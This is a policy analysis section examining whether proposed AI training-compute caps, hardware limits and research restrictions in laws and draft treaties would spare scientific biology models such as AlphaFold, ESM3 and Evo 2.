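Premise 6 is that lawmakers can write a cap that stops frontier models but spares work like AlphaFold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Among those that specify a training ban, the threshold ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Even the lowest is more than 300 times AlphaFold 2's training compute, so none of these bans would cover AlphaFold 2. The premise is harder to defend for the largest biology models and for models that combine biology with language. It also depends on whether governments would limit chips and research as well as training.

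### Four things a government could limit

A cap on training runs sets the maximum number of FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. A hardware cap limits how many fast chips people may run together without supervision, and is usually set in FLOP per second. A limit on generality or capability, such as a ban on AGI, applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A research limit restricts work on better algorithms, because they can achieve the same result with less compute.

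Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine all four in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before developers train it, so they use FLOP as a substitute. They add research limits because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so models just below a fixed cap would otherwise keep getting better.

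Laws also differ in what happens above the threshold. A reporting threshold requires developers to tell a government about their model and perhaps test it, but still allows them to train it, which a prohibition does not. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using thresholds as a first filter, because training compute is easy to estimate before a model exists but is a crude measure of risk. They want tests of the model itself to determine most of what its developer must do. Under a ban at a fixed number of FLOP, such tests could not affect whether a model is allowed. The difference is large for a harmless biology model, because its developers could comply with reporting and testing rules but could not train the model under a ban.

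### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

The best-known threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language, or images or video from text. A model that outputs only protein structures doesn't meet the second condition at any size. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research.

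President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also lists California's bill SB 1047, which would initially have covered models above 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

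None of these rules forbids a training run because of its size, but fixed thresholds cover more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It also considers a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a rule would exempt biology models for longer, but it would be useless as a cap because the threshold would rise with the largest models.

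The proposals for actual bans come from researchers and campaigners. Aguirre would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, and would require training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more to be reported. No model had reached his training cap when he proposed it. Grok 4 would be legal under it, but if training compute has kept growing at its earlier rate, a frontier run finishing now probably would not be.

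Scher and colleagues set their limits much lower:

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| below 10^22 FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring |
| above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), has the same ban at 10^24 FLOP but would also require developers above 10^21 FLOP to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits.

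### Where the biology models stand

The next table applies these limits to four biology models and one frontier model, as if each limit had been in force when the developers trained them and nobody had granted an exemption:

| Limit | AlphaFold 2 (3 × 10^21) | AlphaFold 3 (4 × 10^22) | ESM3 (about 10^24) | Evo 2 (2 × 10^24) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: extra duties above 10^25 | free | free | free | free | extra duties |
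| US order (revoked): reports above 10^23 for biology, 10^26 for other models | free | free | report | report | report |
| Aguirre: reports above 10^25, ban above 10^27 | free | free | free | free | report |
| Scher and colleagues: approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | free | approval | on the line | banned | banned |
| Miotti and Wasil: safeguards above 10^21, ban above 10^24 | safeguards | safeguards | on the line | banned | banned |

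All the proposed caps would allow AlphaFold 2, though the 2023 draft would have required DeepMind to show that it met the safeguards. They would also allow AlphaFold 3, but with conditions. Evo 2 exceeds both of the strictest caps and ESM3 may exceed them, so premise 6 is false for the largest biology models unless the cap is higher or the law exempts them. The developer of a successor to Evo 2 would face the same problem.

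Under the MIRI draft, the developers of a model like AlphaFold 3 would have to submit all their training code and give an international body access to all their data before the training run. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. An academic group that trains on the Protein Data Bank has little confidential data to protect, so OpenFold3 could probably meet these terms. A drug company that trains on its own confidential measurements might abandon the project instead. Scher and colleagues try to reduce the risk of exposure with on-site review, access logs, and a ban on inspectors removing data.

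The results also depend on what counts as one training run. If inspectors added up the training compute for the six or more networks that DeepMind's method needed, AlphaFold 2 would need approval too. The MIRI draft counts large searches over training settings as training, but it is unclear how it would treat networks that developers train separately and then use together.

Proposals also differ on whether to count the compute used to generate training data with other models. The EU's law includes it in its explanation of how to count, as does Aguirre, but Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Including it could roughly double OpenFold3's total. A factor of two hardly matters for a frontier model that is hundreds of times over the limit, but several biology models are close enough to a threshold that it could determine whether they exceed it.

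### General models with a scientific label

The MIRI draft would let a technical body exempt runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities the body considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. The body would need a way to tell scientific models from general ones, and companies would have a strong incentive to blur the difference. The difference is already unclear for GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that gets most of its ability from GPT-5.5.

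One option is to define biology models by their training data, as the US order did. Epoch AI found that this definition can miss models that learn from biological data but train mostly on text. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and learned partly from protein and DNA databases, but it probably fell outside the stricter rule for biology because most of its data was text. Epoch also notes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. All known protein sequences, roughly 1.75 trillion tokens, would make up less than a fifth of such a model's data.

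If mainly biological models were exempt, developers could use the opposite trick. A developer could mix the 1.75 trillion protein tokens with 1.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and the data would still be mainly biological, even though the model would learn from about five times as much text as GPT-3 did. Any rule based on the share of biological data has this weakness, because a company can change the share by adding data it doesn't need.

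A definition based on what a model can do is harder to evade. Aguirre would ease the rules for models with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks", and he lists AlphaFold as highly capable but not general. Under his scheme, AlphaFold's developers would need no permission to train it, though regulators could ask for evidence of safety before its release. But developers can only test a model's abilities after at least partly training it, and by then a forbidden model may already exist. Inspecting the training data in advance would help in the simplest cases. A model trained only on protein sequences can't learn to write English or computer code, so an authority could approve such a run with some confidence.

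Models that combine proteins and language are harder to judge. Biologists could use them to get a design from a description in words, or to ask why a mutation is harmful. Epoch mentions an early example, a version of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA that other researchers trained further on questions and answers about proteins. A much larger model of this type might count as general-purpose because it produces text, even if it could discuss little besides proteins. Its developers could avoid this by connecting a large protein model to a small, separate language model, but that may work less well than training the two together.

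They could also start from an existing general model, which the MIRI draft would let them train further with up to 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of six, that is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion more tokens, or 670 million proteins of average length. ESM-2 was trained on less than a tenth as many proteins. The draft would therefore leave considerable room for adapting today's general models to biology.

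### Agents that run narrow models

A cap on training runs would apply separately to an agent's language model and to the tools it uses. AlphaFold would remain legal, and so would an agent that uses it, provided the agent's language model is legal. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so laboratories could keep the agents they already use.

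Aguirre would instead count the compute from all the models and computations that could have affected an AI system's output, going back to the last point at which a person made a significant change. This would stop a company from evading a cap by dividing a general system into many models that are each small enough to pass. If an agent built on a model the size of Grok 4 ran AlphaFold, AlphaFold would add less than a thousandth of a percent to the agent's total.

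However, this way of counting could burden small scientific models. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent of that size to write the training code for a protein model and uses the code largely unchanged. The agent's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then count toward the protein model's total. The model would stay under the cap, but the laboratory would have to report it even though it was trained on a handful of chips. Regulators could fix this by counting an agent's compute only when the agent supplies training data, but then they would have to decide which contributions matter.

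### Narrow models that could do harm

A narrow biology model can be dangerous, because one that helps researchers prepare for a new virus might also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The model doesn't need goals or a command of language, because its user supplies the intention. Models that design new biological sequences or predict the properties of pathogens are more concerning than one that predicts the shapes of existing proteins. Anyone who wanted to cause harm would also need materials and laboratory skill, so a model is only one part of the risk.

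Few developers of biology models document any precautions. Epoch AI looked for safeguards in its survey of 1,196 models, such as refusing harmful requests, restricting access, or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data:

| Precaution | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
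| Risk assessment before release, all models | 2.5% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, all models | 2.3% |

Many of the 97% of biology models with no reported safeguards do something harmless, such as predicting whether a protein dissolves in water, so their developers had no reason to add any. Epoch relied on what developers published and did not test whether the safeguards work. Still, the striking contrast with frontier language models counts against the idea that narrow models are the safe alternative. The developers of Evo 2 and of the public version of ESM3 removed some virus and pathogen data before training. But both models are available for download, and users with suitable data can train them further to restore what the developers left out.

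A compute cap does little to prevent misuse of biological models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools, which depend more on good data than on compute. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover a very large number of laboratories. The 10^23 threshold in the US order would have covered ESM3 but not a small model trained only on dangerous viruses. Rules against misuse would have to address a model's training data, its capabilities and who may use it.

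Exemptions for science also conflict with concern about misuse. The US order treated biology more strictly than other fields, and Aguirre would put an expert virology model in a higher risk tier even if it were narrow and took no actions. An exemption for every narrow biology model would instead treat such models more leniently.

### Exemptions or a higher cap

The best argument for exemptions is that few cases would need a decision. In early 2024, Epoch knew of only one biological sequence model above 10^23 FLOP and a little over a dozen within a factor of ten of that level. Even if there are now several times as many, experts could review each proposed run above 10^24 FLOP individually. Most of the known gains from scaling in biology lie between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so a strict cap without exemptions would keep developers from finding out whether the gains continue. Exemptions could also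 carry conditions, such as removing pathogen data, that nobody can impose on a small model trained in secret.

The argument against exemptions is that a general model is worth far more money than a protein model, so companies would keep trying to use exemptions to train general models. They could apply for a medical exemption to train on data that also teach reasoning or programming. A laboratory with permission to train a biology model at 10^25 FLOP would have enough chips to train a forbidden general model too, and inspectors would have to make sure it didn't. Governments might be lenient with their own companies. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so disputes about trade or Taiwan could delay a cancer model.

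Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by setting a higher cap of 10^25 FLOP, which would allow every biology model in the table without requiring a definition of "narrow". Such a cap would still have blocked Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to Kumar and Manning, and nearly every frontier model since. But it would also allow some capable general models. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of its time, had used only about 3 × 10^24.

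Premise 6 therefore holds, at least for now, without any exemption if the cap is 10^25 FLOP or more. If biological language models keep growing at the rate Epoch estimates, the training compute of the largest would rise from Evo 2's level to 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months and to Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 in under five years, unless developers ran short of data first.

### Limits on chips

Governments can credibly cap training runs only if they know where the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could do the calculations for AlphaFold 2's training run in five or six days, so a laboratory could still repeat it outside a monitored facility. AlphaFold 3's run would take more than three months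 at the 30% utilisation assumed for it, and ESM3's about five years.

DeepMind would have had to train both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in a monitored data centre, because its equipment exceeded the proposed limits. The chips that trained AlphaFold 2 were together only about as fast as eight H100s, but they had some 2,000 gigabytes of memory, against a limit of 1,280. The 256 A100s used for AlphaFold 3 were about as fast as 81 H100s. Using a monitored data centre need not be a great burden, since the owners could keep their chips and scientists already rent computers remotely.

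The hardware rules would affect other fields more. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the systems that would need monitoring, which includes machines that run climate and physics simulations without any AI. To prevent secret training, the technical body could slow the connections between chips or limit the precision of their calculations, but some scientific simulations need fast connections and high precision. The draft allows different treatment for different facilities, so the body could spare these machines, but someone would have to check that they were not training AI.

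By default, scientists in countries outside the treaty could no longer buy AI chips from members, though they could still rent them under supervision. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and allows limits on yearly production. This would do little harm to protein models, because existing chips are fast enough for them. Chips might also become cheaper for scientists if companies could no longer use them for frontier training, unless production fell as much as demand.

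Enforcement gets harder as the limits get lower. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of a treaty to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Epoch has used public records and satellite images to locate facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. A low cap would therefore mean inspecting many ordinary university and company laboratories, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

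### Limits on research

AlphaFold's developers borrowed ideas from general AI research, so a cap could also harm later scientific models by cutting off such ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) tested how much research would continue under a cap. (He co-wrote the MIRI draft and is not the Matthew Barnett who argues for faster AI development.) He listed 36 improvements used to train two large open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used for the original paper's experiments and the speed of the researchers' hardware.

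About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible under a cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Nine of the improvements needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although researchers needed many chips to test some of them. Peter Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

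The study covers only published experiments. It leaves out failed experiments, later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale, and improvements that companies keep secret, so more research might depend on large computers than its figures suggest. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more efficiently, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early. The more serious uncertainty is how fast the compute used in such experiments will grow. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if this continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop. A cap at that level might then slow research noticeably.

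The finding is mostly good for narrow science, because new general methods would keep appearing under a cap. But the same progress would allow more capable models under the same cap, so an authority would have to lower it by a factor of about three each year to hold capabilities constant. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to AlphaFold 3's training compute in about three years and to AlphaFold 2's in a little over five. Better methods might also reduce the compute that protein models need, but not necessarily as quickly.

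Scher and colleagues want to avoid this by restricting the research itself. Their draft permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, but restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose systems. The boundary would be hard to draw in advance. The transformer, for example, began as a method for translation, so a regulator who read the paper in 2017 would probably have allowed it. A regulator who recognised its importance would have stopped it, which would also have prevented AlphaFold 2.

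The draft would also affect new methods within biology. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, because an unfamiliar technique might be a sign of forbidden research. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates were new, but each of its training runs was small enough to be exempt. AlphaFold 3 was above the limit, so DeepMind and Isomorphic would have needed approval for their way of applying diffusion to atoms before training the full model. Scientists would depend on how quickly the list's keepers could distinguish new methods for proteins from new methods for general AI, even though some methods serve both purposes.
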